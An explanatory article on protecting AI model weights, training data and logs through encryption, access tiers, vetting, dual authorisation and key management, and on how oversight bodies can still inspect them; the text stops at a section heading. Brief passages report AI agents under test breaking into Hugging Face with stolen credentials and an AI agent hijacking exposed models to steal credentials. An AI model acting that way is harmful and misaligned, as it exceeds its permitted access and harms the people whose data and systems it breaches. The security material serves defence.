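# Encryption and access tiers for the data of AI systems, and how oversight bodies can still inspect them

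## The data an AI system holds, its attackers and the basic terms

Data security for AI systems covers the data that goes into an AI model, the data that makes up the model, and the data that comes out of it. It relies on two tools. Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a secret number called a key. Access control sets which people and programs may read or change which data. Banks, hospitals and armies used both long before large language models (AI models that read and write text) existed, and much of what protects an AI company today is ordinary computer security. AI changes two things. The model is a file, so a thief who copies the file has the product. Also, outsiders with a mandate to examine AI systems, such as regulators, independent evaluators, courts and legislatures, need to see some of the data that the owner is trying to protect.

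### What a thief or saboteur gains

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they are usually what attackers most want. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), compares stealing the weights of a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) with reproducing them. Reproducing them takes the training data, the methods and a huge amount of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief needs only the architecture, which is the layout into which the numbers fit, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A skilled thief might work out the architecture from the weights file itself. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage rules,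 and nobody can undo the leak. By 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two. A saboteur who can overwrite the weights file can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

Alteration of training data is often a bigger worry than theft. A model learns its decision rules from examples, so an attacker who can change the examples can change the rules. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, starts from this point. The damage can spread because developers build new models on top of existing ones. Theft matters less for much of this data, since developers often scrape it from the public web or buy it from commercial suppliers, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that trains a model on its patients' records.

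Developers also hold know-how, including training recipes, model designs and methods for running a model cheaply. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, reported that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance roughly every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while stolen know-how gives a head start on the next several models, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it or can find a buyer who does. Know-how is also much harder to protect. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a company can watch for transfers of that size leaving its network, but an engineer can reveal a good idea in conversation, which encryption can't prevent.

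Prompts and outputs are the traffic between a model and its users. Users type in contracts, symptoms and unreleased source code, and anyone who intercepts the traffic can read all of it. Outputs can repeat or summarise what the user put in, so NSA advises organisations to give an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A rival that collects enough of a model's outputs can also use them to train an imitation. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, among the ways to steal a model without obtaining its weights.

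Logs, the records of who did what and when, are easy to overlook. They may contain copies of the prompts, and RAND's list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. An intruder or a dishonest employee can also edit the logs to remove evidence of their other actions, and a later investigator may have little else to go on.

Attackers steal credentials, meaning passwords and the digital tokens that programs use in place of passwords, because they give access to everything else and can be sold. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Google's threat researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company blocks the first account. Buyers can use a model at someone else's expense, but they don't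 get its weights. Attackers have also begun to automate the theft. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code) that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal more credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

The attacker may be an AI system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026) reported that the agents got in by combining stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws, and that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

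Sensor records come from the cameras, microphones and positioning systems of drones, cars and robots. A thief learns where the machine has been and what its operator wanted to look at, and a saboteur who can feed the machine false readings can steer what it does. A single reading may be harmless even when a month of readings reveals a patrol route. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information in the United States, addresses this problem by allowing officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. The same reasoning applies to logs and prompts.

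### Stored, transmitted and in use

Security engineers sort data into three states. Data is at rest when it sits on a disk, in transit when it moves across a network, and in use when a processor is working on it. A model's weights pass through all three as they sit in storage, travel to a server, and load into the memory of the chips that run the model.

Weights can stay encrypted in storage and in transit, since nothing needs to read them. When the model is in use, the chip ordinarily needs the actual numbers, so the server decrypts them, and an intruder or administrator with full control of that server may be able to copy them out of memory. If a model serves the public around the clock, its weights are exposed in this way the whole time. RAND introduces its recommended defences in an order that reflects the difficulty. It places encryption of stored weights in the most basic of its five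 sets of measures, encryption in transit in the second, and protection in use only in the fourth, with the qualifier "when available".

When a supplier describes a product as encrypted, the first question is in which state the data is encrypted. A chatbot may encrypt a message on its way from a phone to the data centre and then store the conversation in readable form for years.

### Encryption and authorisation

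Encryption makes data unreadable without the key, while authorisation determines who may use the key. People tend to confuse the two.

Suppose a company keeps its weights on an encrypted drive, and the server decrypts them for any employee who logs in. A thief who buys one employee's password can log in and get the weights in readable form. The encryption works as designed but doesn't stop the theft, because the company has authorised far too many people. Now suppose the company allows only five people to open the file but doesn't encrypt it. A thief can remove the drive and read the file on another computer, which doesn't enforce the first computer's access list.

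The first kind of failure is probably more common. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate methods of attack, the methods they considered feasible even for amateurs included exploiting exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. AI adds another version of this failure. An internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may show a restricted document to an employee who has no permission to open it. The assistant passes on contents it already had access to, without anyone breaking a cipher or stealing a password.

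Encryption by itself hides data but does not reliably show whether someone has changed it. To detect changes, NSA recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change when the data changes, and digital signatures, which tie each revision of a dataset to the person who made the change.

### What "military-grade encryption" means

No standard is called "military-grade encryption". BGR's *Here's What 'Military-Grade' Encryption Really Means* explains that sellers who use the phrase almost always mean AES-256, a public encryption standard with a 256-bit key, and that the phrase implies no testing, certification or endorsement by any military. Anyone may use AES-256, including criminals such as those behind the TeslaCrypt ransomware, who did. TechRadar's *There's no such thing as 'military-grade encryption'* grants the phrase one merit, which is that it correctly tells lay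 buyers the method is strong and proven.

The phrase has some basis in fact, because the US government protects its own secrets with AES. CNSS's *National Policy on the Use of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2003), from the committee that sets security policy for American national security systems, permitted any AES key length for information up to Secret and required at least 192 bits for Top Secret. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) now prescribes 256-bit keys at every classification level. In a conference presentation on the suite, Stern (2026) anticipated no major revisions during the move to quantum-resistant methods.

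But a company that advertises AES-256 has matched only one part of military practice, the algorithm, which is free to download. The 2003 policy defines approved cryptography as an approved algorithm, an implementation approved for a particular environment, and a supporting system for managing keys. A phone app that uses the same algorithm as an army radio would still fail the second and third conditions. NSA requires commercial products in national security systems to pass formal validation, and has separate guidance for what it calls high-grade equipment. Obama's order also limits who may see classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, and the person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning a task that requires that particular information. They may not take the information off official premises without authorisation.

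### Three scales that look alike

Three rankings come up constantly in this field. All of them run from low to high, and people mix them up.

A secrecy label marks how much harm disclosing a piece of data would do. The United States labels information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. An access tier sets what a person or program may read or change. A security level describes the most capable attacker that an organisation's defences can withstand.

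Suppose a contractor holds a file labelled Secret. An engineer there has clearance for Top Secret, which outranks the label, but should not see the file because they work on another project and have no need to know. A foreign intelligence service has no clearance, but it steals the file because the contractor's defences were built to stop hobbyists. The label and the access decision were right, but the security level was too low for the file.

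RAND devised the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that AI policy discussions commonly use. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker and gives a rough size for the attacker's operation.

| Level | Attacker the defences should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
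| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

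The steps between the rows are large. In a press release, RAND (2024) gave the example of an attacker trying to find and exploit an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software. An amateur would have less than a 20 percent chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80 percent. These figures are expert judgements that draw on interviews with 32 specialists. The specialists agreed much more closely about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the estimates for weaker attackers are more reliable. RAND wrote that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers or most of them, but that one could only plausibly claim this for SL5. The levels are guidelines, and nobody certifies systems against them.

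SL3 is the first level that covers dishonest employees, so a company can fully meet SL2 without claiming any protection against its own staff. SL1, the lowest level, already includes best-effort encryption of the weights, along with multifactor login, staff training and many other measures, so a company could encrypt every file with AES-256 and still fall short of it.

An organisation can have more than one security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and know-how, and a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on know-how. The term "Security Level 3" also appears in FIPS 140, a US government standard for encryption modules, where it rates the module. A buyer cannot infer from a storage device's FIPS 140 rating whether its owner could withstand a crime syndicate.

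### The oversight problem

All these defences restrict access, so they can keep out inspectors as well as spies. RAND advises companies that aim for SL3 to reduce the number of people with authorised access to the weights, and its list of ways to steal weights includes access that the organisation itself has approved. This advice gives an owner a defensible reason to turn an evaluator away, but an owner with something to hide can give the same reason, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart. Governments faced this problem long before AI. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and it gives an office in the National Archives authority to review agencies' secrecy programmes on site. But an agency that sees an exceptional risk to national security may ask the President to deny that office specific categories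 of information, and the office has no access to them until the President responds.

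## Setting access tiers for people and programs

An organisation has to decide which staff may see which data before it can decide what to show an inspector. The usual procedure has six steps. The organisation labels its data, defines tiers of permission, vets the people who will hold them, grants access only for tasks that need it, requires two people for the most serious actions, and keeps reviewing and withdrawing access. The last step is the easiest to neglect because skipping it causes no visible failure.

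### Labelling the data

A useful label comes with rules for handling the data. Companies can adopt a ready-made scheme from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, *Data Security Levels*, which has labels from 0 to 5+ and rules for storing and sharing data at each level. Data without a label doesn't count as classified under the scheme, so a company that adopts it has to search for unlabelled files. A cautious default is to give each new file the highest label of anything that went into it. An AI developer that gives its model weights the highest label should give the same label to backups, half-trained versions and compressed copies, since a thief can run those too.

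The United States classifies national security information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. A good deal of other sensitive material is officially unclassified. The Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Security Briefing* gives two examples, controlled unclassified information and unclassified controlled nuclear information, and tells staff that both need special handling.

The US Department of Defense uses another scale, called impact levels, to set requirements for commercial cloud providers that hold military data. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, and Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. The department merged Levels 1 and 3 into their neighbours. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*,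 Level 6 builds on the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adding the strictest baseline for civilian government clouds and further rules for classified systems. An impact level applies to a cloud service, so a company that rents Level 6 computing must still decide which of its people may log in.

### Rules for reading and writing

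Restricting people to data at or below their own tier isn't enough to protect it, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) illustrates the problem with three users. Tom lets Dick read a private file but doesn't let Harry. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. Harry can then read the contents even though the system has enforced Tom's permissions exactly as he set them.

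Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, laid the foundations of a model that closes this gap. They worked at MITRE, a research corporation that serves the US government. In Sandhu's simplified version of the model, every file and every running program has a label, and the system enforces two rules that users cannot override:

- A program may read a file only if L(program) ≥ L(file), where L is the label.
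- A program may write to a file only if L(program) ≤ L(file).

No person or program may read data above its tier or write data below it. Ordinary permissions also apply, so the system can still refuse a program that meets both conditions.

In a system with two labels, High and Low, Tom's file is High and Harry may run only Low programs. If Dick runs the doctored editor at High, it can read the file, but any copy it makes must also be High, so Harry can't open it. If he runs it at Low, it can't read the file. The writing rule applies to programs, not people. Someone with a High tier may write a Low memo, because the organisation trusts its staff not to put secrets in it, but they have to log in at Low first.

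These rules protect secrecy but not accuracy, and they even let a Low program damage a High file by writing to it. Kenneth Biba's model, from the 1970s, protects integrity by reversing both rules. A program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to data no more trustworthy than itself. Suppose a company's training program has High integrity and text from the public web has Low. The training program can't read the web text, which might contain planted examples, and the program that collects the text can't alter the training program's High files.

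| Program | File | Bell–LaPadula (secrecy) allows | Biba (integrity) allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Read and write | Read and write |
| High | Low | Read only | Write only |
| Low | High | Write only | Read only |
| Low | Low | Read and write | Read and write |

An organisation that used a single label for both secrecy and integrity would block all movement between High and Low. Sandhu instead gives each file separate labels for the two, so software that anyone may read can still have High integrity. The permission to write upwards is also useful for logs. In Sandhu's design for an ordinary business system, every program can add to the audit log but only the system managers can read it.

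Applied strictly, both models would stop an AI company from operating, because it needs web text for training and sells customers at Low answers computed from High weights. Real systems therefore make exceptions, which create much of the risk. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume of the MITRE work, exempted trusted programs from the writing rule, but only if someone had demonstrated that they would not leak, which is hard to do for a language model.

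*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a staging area for incoming data. The document is a preliminary draft of the requirements for an AI developer to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. All outside data would wait in the staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until it passed automated screening. People would review what the screening flagged, or a sample of it. In effect, the screening raises the data's integrity label. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

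Even without exceptions, the secrecy rules have a further weakness, because programs can communicate by means other than files. A High program can fill and release the computer's memory in a pattern, and a Low program can detect the pattern by requesting memory and noting when the system refuses. Sandhu puts the capacity of such covert channels at up to several million bits per second where nobody has tried to reduce it. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would take a few weeks to leak, and a 256-bit key less than a thousandth of a second.

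The other weakness concerns changes to the labels. McLean (1987) invented a "System Z" that responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level and granting access. It satisfies both of Bell and LaPadula's rules at every moment, yet protects nothing. Some defenders replied that the model implicitly forbids changing the label of data in use. McLean answered that the original model contains no such principle, and that one of its own worked-out rules violates it. He also thought a total ban on changing labels would make a system too restrictive to use. So an organisation has to treat the power to relabel data as one of its most serious permissions.

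### Vetting the people

US agencies decide how deeply to vet someone by estimating how much damage a person in that position could do, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. To get a clearance, according to RAND, a person must have duties that require classified information, and an agency must sponsor them, investigate their background, and find them eligible. Eligibility alone doesn't give them access to classified information, because the agency must also grant the clearance and the need-to-know rule still applies. The Department of Energy has its own clearances, Q and L, which correspond roughly to Top Secret and Secret.

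American agencies used to reinvestigate people at intervals of several years and are now moving to continuous vetting, in which automated checks run all the time. ClearanceJobs' *Trusted Workforce Enters Phase 3 with Emphasis on Implementation* (2024) notes that employees must still report their own problems, and that prompt reporting counts in their favour when adverse information turns up.

A private AI company has no access to a clearance system unless it works under a government contract. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose that companies run a similar system of their own, with five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company assigns a level to every position, from ordinary corporate access at the lowest level to custody of the weights at the highest, and reviews the assignment every year. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire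 for clearance applicants. Each level adds obligations to those of the level below.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard non-disclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
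| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and with referees | Notice of travel, acknowledgement of dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the company |

The company would screen people again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The levels also control physical access. Rooms with network access to protected models are "Red Zones", and only SenL-5 staff may enter them without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers and SenL-4 employees, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

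Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether any private vetting can suffice at SL5 or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared government information or new legal powers. Their doubt seems justified, because SL5 is meant to withstand the most capable states and private vetting relies on sources that a company can lawfully consult, which don't include intelligence files. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard and how much employee monitoring California and Illinois law permits. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web version of the screening rule, allows companies to use either a formal government partnership or the SenL scheme, and says the partnership gives the strongest assurance. This version appears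 to be a working copy, so the wording may change.

Even government vetting looks mainly at a person's past, so more investigation can't remove the risk that a foreign service may approach them after they are hired, or steal an honest person's password. Monitoring is meant to cover the time after hiring. NIST reports compelling evidence that some kinds of insider crime follow a visible pattern of disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues, but it warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises serious privacy concerns.

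Few companies are close to SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for SL3, the first level that covers insiders. An organisation could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months.

### Granting access by need to know

Rank alone can't express need to know, so a label pairs a rank with a set of subjects, called compartments, as in (High, {weights}). A person can read a file only if their rank is at least as high as the file's and their set contains every subject in the file's set.

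An engineer with the label (High, {weights}) can read a file labelled (Low, {weights}) but not one labelled (Low, {customer logs}), even though that file's rank is lower than theirs. If a colleague with access to both subjects writes a report from a High weights file and a Low customer log, it takes the label (High, {weights, customer logs}), and the engineer can't read the report either.

Four ranks and eight projects allow 4 × 2⁸, or 1,024, possible labels. Sandhu cites an example based on common military practice that used only 21 of them, so the large number of possible labels needn't be a burden if someone keeps the list of labels in use short.

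A person who needs access to data may have a conflict of interest because of what they have already seen. Sandhu describes a policy for consultants, the Chinese Wall, under which anyone who reads one bank's files loses access to those of every other bank. They may still read the files of one oil company. A cloud provider that serves rival AI developers could apply the same rule to its support engineers.

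Computer systems usually control access by role, by attribute or by both. In role-based access, an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "training engineer" and then assigns people to it. In attribute-based access, the system decides each request using facts about the person, the data and the circumstances.

Suppose Ana is a training engineer on Project A and asks to open a Project B file from home. If the system has one role for all training engineers, it lets her in. A system that checks attributes can require that her project match the file's, that her vetting be up to date and that she be on a company machine in a secure room. It would refuse her because she is on the wrong project and is working from home. A role-based system could also check her project if each project had its own role, but covering every combination of five tiers, 20 projects and three sites could require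 as many as 300 roles, and few administrators would keep those accurate.

Roles are easier to inspect than attributes. To find out who can read the weights, an auditor can list everyone with the relevant role. With attributes, the auditor has to run the rule against every employee and every circumstance. Attributes also make other records security-critical. If the personnel database still puts Ana on a project she left, the system will let her in, and anyone who can edit the database can grant themselves access. A reasonable compromise is to use a small number of roles for broad duties and attributes for project, location and expiry date. Any method has to cover AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, and outside evaluators, whose access may range from a model's outputs to all of its internals.

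### Two people for the gravest actions

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one person, however well vetted. For an AI developer, these include copying the weights out of their usual storage, changing labels, switching off logs and exporting keys. Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve each such action. Thiergart and colleagues consider it particularly important because private vetting is weak. They would apply it above all to protected models and their keys. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people would have to be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce the rule through an approval system or by splitting a key among several holders.

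To illustrate how much these measures might help, assume that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, whether through bribery, blackmail or a stolen login, and that these events are independent. The 0.1% is chosen for easy arithmetic. The chance of at least one breach per year among n people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 63% for 1,000 people and 2% for 20.

Now suppose that any two of the 20 people must act together. They form 190 pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are compromised is one in a million, so the chance that at least one pair is compromised is about 0.02%.

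| People with access | One compromised person is enough | Two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |

Dual authorisation does much less for the larger group, where there is a 26% chance that at least two people are compromised in the same year, though they would still have to be working for the same attacker or find each other. It therefore helps to shorten the access list first. The list also has to include everyone who can reach the weights by any route. If 20 researchers can open the weights but 80 system administrators and backup operators can reach the same disks, the right number is 100.

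The 0.02% figure assumes that each person is compromised independently, which isn't true in practice. If a compromised employee has a one in ten chance of recruiting a colleague, the risk rises to about 0.2%. Shared weaknesses can be worse. If there is a 0.5% yearly chance that a flaw in the login system gives an attacker control of all 20 accounts, the total risk is at least 0.5%, and the second approval adds almost no protection against that attack. A tired approver who signs whatever arrives brings the risk back towards 2%, because one compromised person is again enough.

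NIST recommends rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Approvers can also use separate devices and different login methods, and report to different managers. Even then, they aren't fully independent, so the 0.02% figure isn't a sound estimate of anyone's real risk. NIST also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when safety requires an immediate response.

### Reviewing and revoking

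A person's permissions should change when they change jobs. In Microsoft's guide *Personnel Security*, the personnel department, user account administrators and the person's manager all help update access after a transfer, and system owners periodically confirm the remaining permissions. Thiergart and colleagues would also let a warning sign from monitoring trigger new screening or immediate suspension between scheduled reviews.

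Access reviews often fail because managers approve long lists of permissions without reading them. As a result, an engineer who has worked on four teams keeps the access of all four, and a contractor's account stays active after the contract ends. These problems are easy to find by looking for accounts that still work after their owners have left, permissions that nobody has used for months, and people with much more access than colleagues in the same job. Giving each permission an expiry date helps, because access then ends unless someone decides to renew it.

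Employees over-label documents because they may get into trouble for choosing too low a label but rarely for choosing one too high. Some systems have also over-labelled files automatically. Under an early rule called the high-water mark, any file a user opened took on the highest label the user had open at the time, so a dictionary became Top Secret if someone checked a spelling in it while writing a Top Secret report. Signs of over-labelling include a growing share of files at the top label, very few files ever moved to a lower one, and staff who move work to private email because the official system is too slow. Over-labelling also enlarges the top tier, because more people need top access to do ordinary work. If the number with that access grows from 20 to 200, the illustrative risk from a single compromised person rises from 2% to 18%. Oversight also becomes harder, because inspectors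 need special permission to read routine documents.

Emergency accounts exist because strict rules can lock out the people who have to fix a failure at night. Such an account typically bypasses tiers, need to know and dual authorisation, which makes it an attractive target. Warning signs include a login with no matching emergency on record, routine use on working days, and a shared password that nobody has changed since the last incident. A safer arrangement sends an alert to several people whenever anyone uses the account, keeps a log that the user can't edit, and has someone else review the session and replace the password the next day.

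The hardest failure to detect is someone combining harmless items to uncover a secret. An AI developer's electricity use, chip deliveries and engineers' travel bookings may each deserve a low label, but a rival could use them together to work out where and when the next big training run will start. The formal models don't account for this. In a simple ranking, as Sandhu explains, a combination takes the highest label among its parts, so any number of Low items together remain Low. Compartments help only with combinations that someone has foreseen. For instance, an organisation can make salary and medical records separate subjects and restrict who may hold both. The compilation rule in Obama's order works only if an official notices the danger first. Each individual request is legitimate, and the only trace may be one account that reads an unusual number of low-label records from unrelated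 parts of the organisation.

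## Encrypting stored and transmitted data and managing the keys

Access tiers protect data only while it stays on computers that enforce them. They do not protect a backup disk that a courier loses or traffic that runs through a telephone company's cables. Encryption protects both, and leaves a 32-byte key to guard instead of terabytes of data. But a thief who has the encrypted file needs only that key to read it, so key handling matters at least as much as the choice of cipher.

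### How AES-256-GCM works

AES-256 uses a 256-bit key to turn a 128-bit (16-byte) block of data into another block that looks random. Anyone with the key can reverse this. To protect a whole file, software applies AES to many blocks in a set pattern called a mode. The usual choice is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which hides the data and also detects changes to it.

GCM needs the key, the data and a nonce, a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. It works as follows:

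1. The software joins the nonce to a 32-bit counter, which makes a 128-bit block, and encrypts that block with AES. It adds one to the counter and repeats until it has as many random-looking bits as the file has. These bits are the keystream.
2. It combines the file with the keystream by exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the encrypted text. Combining it with the same keystream again restores the file.
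3. It computes a 128-bit tag from the encrypted text and stores the nonce, the encrypted text and the tag together. The nonce doesn't have to be secret.
4. The reader's software recomputes the tag and compares the two. If they differ, the file has changed since someone encrypted it, and the software must reject it.

The tag comes from a polynomial. Let H be the result of encrypting a block of zeros, and let X₁ to Xₘ be the blocks of encrypted text, followed by a block that records the length. Then

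tag = AES(nonce, 1) ⊕ (X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ Xₘ·H),

where the multiplication takes place in a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements. Someone without the key knows neither H nor the first term, which acts as a mask, so they can't work out the right tag for an altered file. The software can also feed readable labels, such as a file name, into the same formula, which protects them from alteration without hiding them. A valid tag proves only that someone with the key wrote the file. If 20 people have the key, it takes a digital signature to show which of them did.

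A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. An attacker with a billion machines, each testing a billion billion keys per second, would need about 10⁴² years on average to find the key. The universe is about 10¹⁰ years old. A large quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to search in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶, but at a billion steps per second that would still take about 10²² years.

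These figures apply only to random keys. If software derives the key directly from a password of eight lower-case letters, the key has only about 209 billion possible values, and an attacker who makes a billion guesses a second can try them all in three and a half minutes.

The figures also hold only if nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, and researchers have started using AI models to look for one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the Mythos Preview model found on a weakened form of AES-128, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. But the attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choice, which no real system could process, and AES-256 has 14 rounds. Programming errors are a more immediate danger. The same model found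 exploitable mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption.

### What a repeated nonce gives away

Two files encrypted with the same key and the same nonce have the same keystream. If the keystream is 0110, the file 1010 becomes 1100, and the file 0011 becomes 0101. An eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted files gets 1100 ⊕ 0101 = 1001. The keystream cancels out, so this is the same result as XORing the original files, 1010 ⊕ 0011 = 1001. An eavesdropper who knows the first file can therefore read the second without the key.

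An AI company could easily make the mistake of encrypting two files with the same key and nonce. Suppose it publishes the weights of one model, trains a private version of the same size, and stores both encrypted this way. Anyone who obtains the two encrypted files can use the public weights to recover the keystream, then use the keystream to decrypt the private weights.

Reusing a nonce also makes the authentication tags forgeable. Two tags made with the same nonce contain the same mask, so XORing them cancels the mask and leaves an equation in which H is the only unknown. An attacker can solve it for a short list of candidates and then forge tags for altered files. A saboteur who wants to change a model's behaviour would find forging tags more useful than reading the model.

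Software can generate nonces at random or with a counter. A working counter never repeats a nonce, but nonces will repeat if an engineer restores a server from an old backup, or if two servers share a key and both start counting from zero. Random nonces avoid these problems but have a small chance of repeating. To limit that chance, NIST's 2007 standard for GCM, Special Publication 800-38D, allows at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages per key when the nonces are random.

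### Encrypting a model of two terabytes

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. GCM can't encrypt it as one message because the 32-bit counter would run out and start to repeat. The NIST standard therefore caps a message at 2³⁹ − 256 bits, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB (one GiB is 2³⁰ bytes). At that limit, the model needs at least 30 messages, each with its own nonce. NIST has been planning to revise the standard, which dates from 2007, so designers should check the limits in the edition in force at the time.

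Thirty huge messages would be awkward to use, because software shouldn't act on any part of a message until it has checked the tag, and would have to hold 64 GiB until then. Pieces of 1 MiB (2²⁰ bytes) are more practical, since the software can check each one right away and load many in parallel. The model then needs 1,907,349 pieces, each with its own nonce. At 12 bytes per nonce and 16 per tag, the nonces and tags add about 53 megabytes, or less than 0.003% of the file. If the nonces are random, the chance that any two match is about two in 10¹⁷.

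Cutting the file up creates a new weakness, however. Each piece has its own valid tag, so a saboteur could swap two pieces, drop one, or restore one from an older version, and every tag would still pass. The remedy is for the labels that each tag protects to include the model's name and version, the piece's position and the total number of pieces.

The limit of 2³² messages per key also allows for only about 2,250 copies of this model. A training run that saves a full copy every hour would reach the limit in 94 days if it used one key throughout. Giving each saved copy a new key avoids this, but the company then has to manage thousands of keys.

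### Data keys, master keys and hardware modules

Large systems manage all these keys in a hierarchy. The master key at the top is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and does calculations with them internally. The data keys below it each cover one file or group of files.

To store a new file, a server generates a random data key, encrypts the file with it, and sends the key to the module. The module wraps (encrypts) the data key under the master key, which never leaves the module, and sends back the result. The server stores the wrapped key next to the file and erases the plain one. To read the file later, a server logs in to the module and submits the wrapped key. The module checks the server's permission, records the request, and returns the data key.

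This means that rotating the master key (replacing it on a schedule) takes little work. A company with 50,000 files only has to rewrap 50,000 short keys, about 2 megabytes in all, and can leave the files as they are. Rotation limits how much a future leak would reveal, but it doesn't protect files whose data keys a thief has already copied, so the right response to a leak depends on what was exposed.

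| What leaked | Response | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A server's login to the module | Disable the login and search the module's records for keys it requested | Every file whose data key the thief obtained |
| One data key | Re-encrypt that file under a new key | Copies of the old encrypted file that the thief already has |
| The master key | Replace the master key and all data keys, and re-encrypt every file | Every encrypted file that the thief copied together with its wrapped key |

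Revoking a key therefore stops future use but can't take back data that has already been decrypted. Destroying every copy of a file's data key goes further, because it makes all encrypted copies of the file unreadable, including backups the organisation has lost track of. A captured drone can protect its records the same way. Losing a key by accident has the same effect, so a company that loses its only master key can no longer read any of the data that key protects.

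The module can't distinguish a legitimate request from one that an intruder makes with a stolen login. Operators can limit how many keys it returns per hour and require two people to approve the release of keys to model weights. A stricter setup releases a key only to hardware that has proved which code it is running. The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues would give each AI chip its own key store, which the surrounding computer can't read.

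They would also physically cap the rate at which data can leave the isolated network zone that holds the weights, so that copying out terabytes would take impractically long. The cap is a strong defence against someone who has to copy out the whole file, but an attacker who has taken an encrypted backup from somewhere else could smuggle out just the 32-byte key. Encrypted copies outside the zone therefore still need their own restrictions.

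### FIPS 140-3 validation

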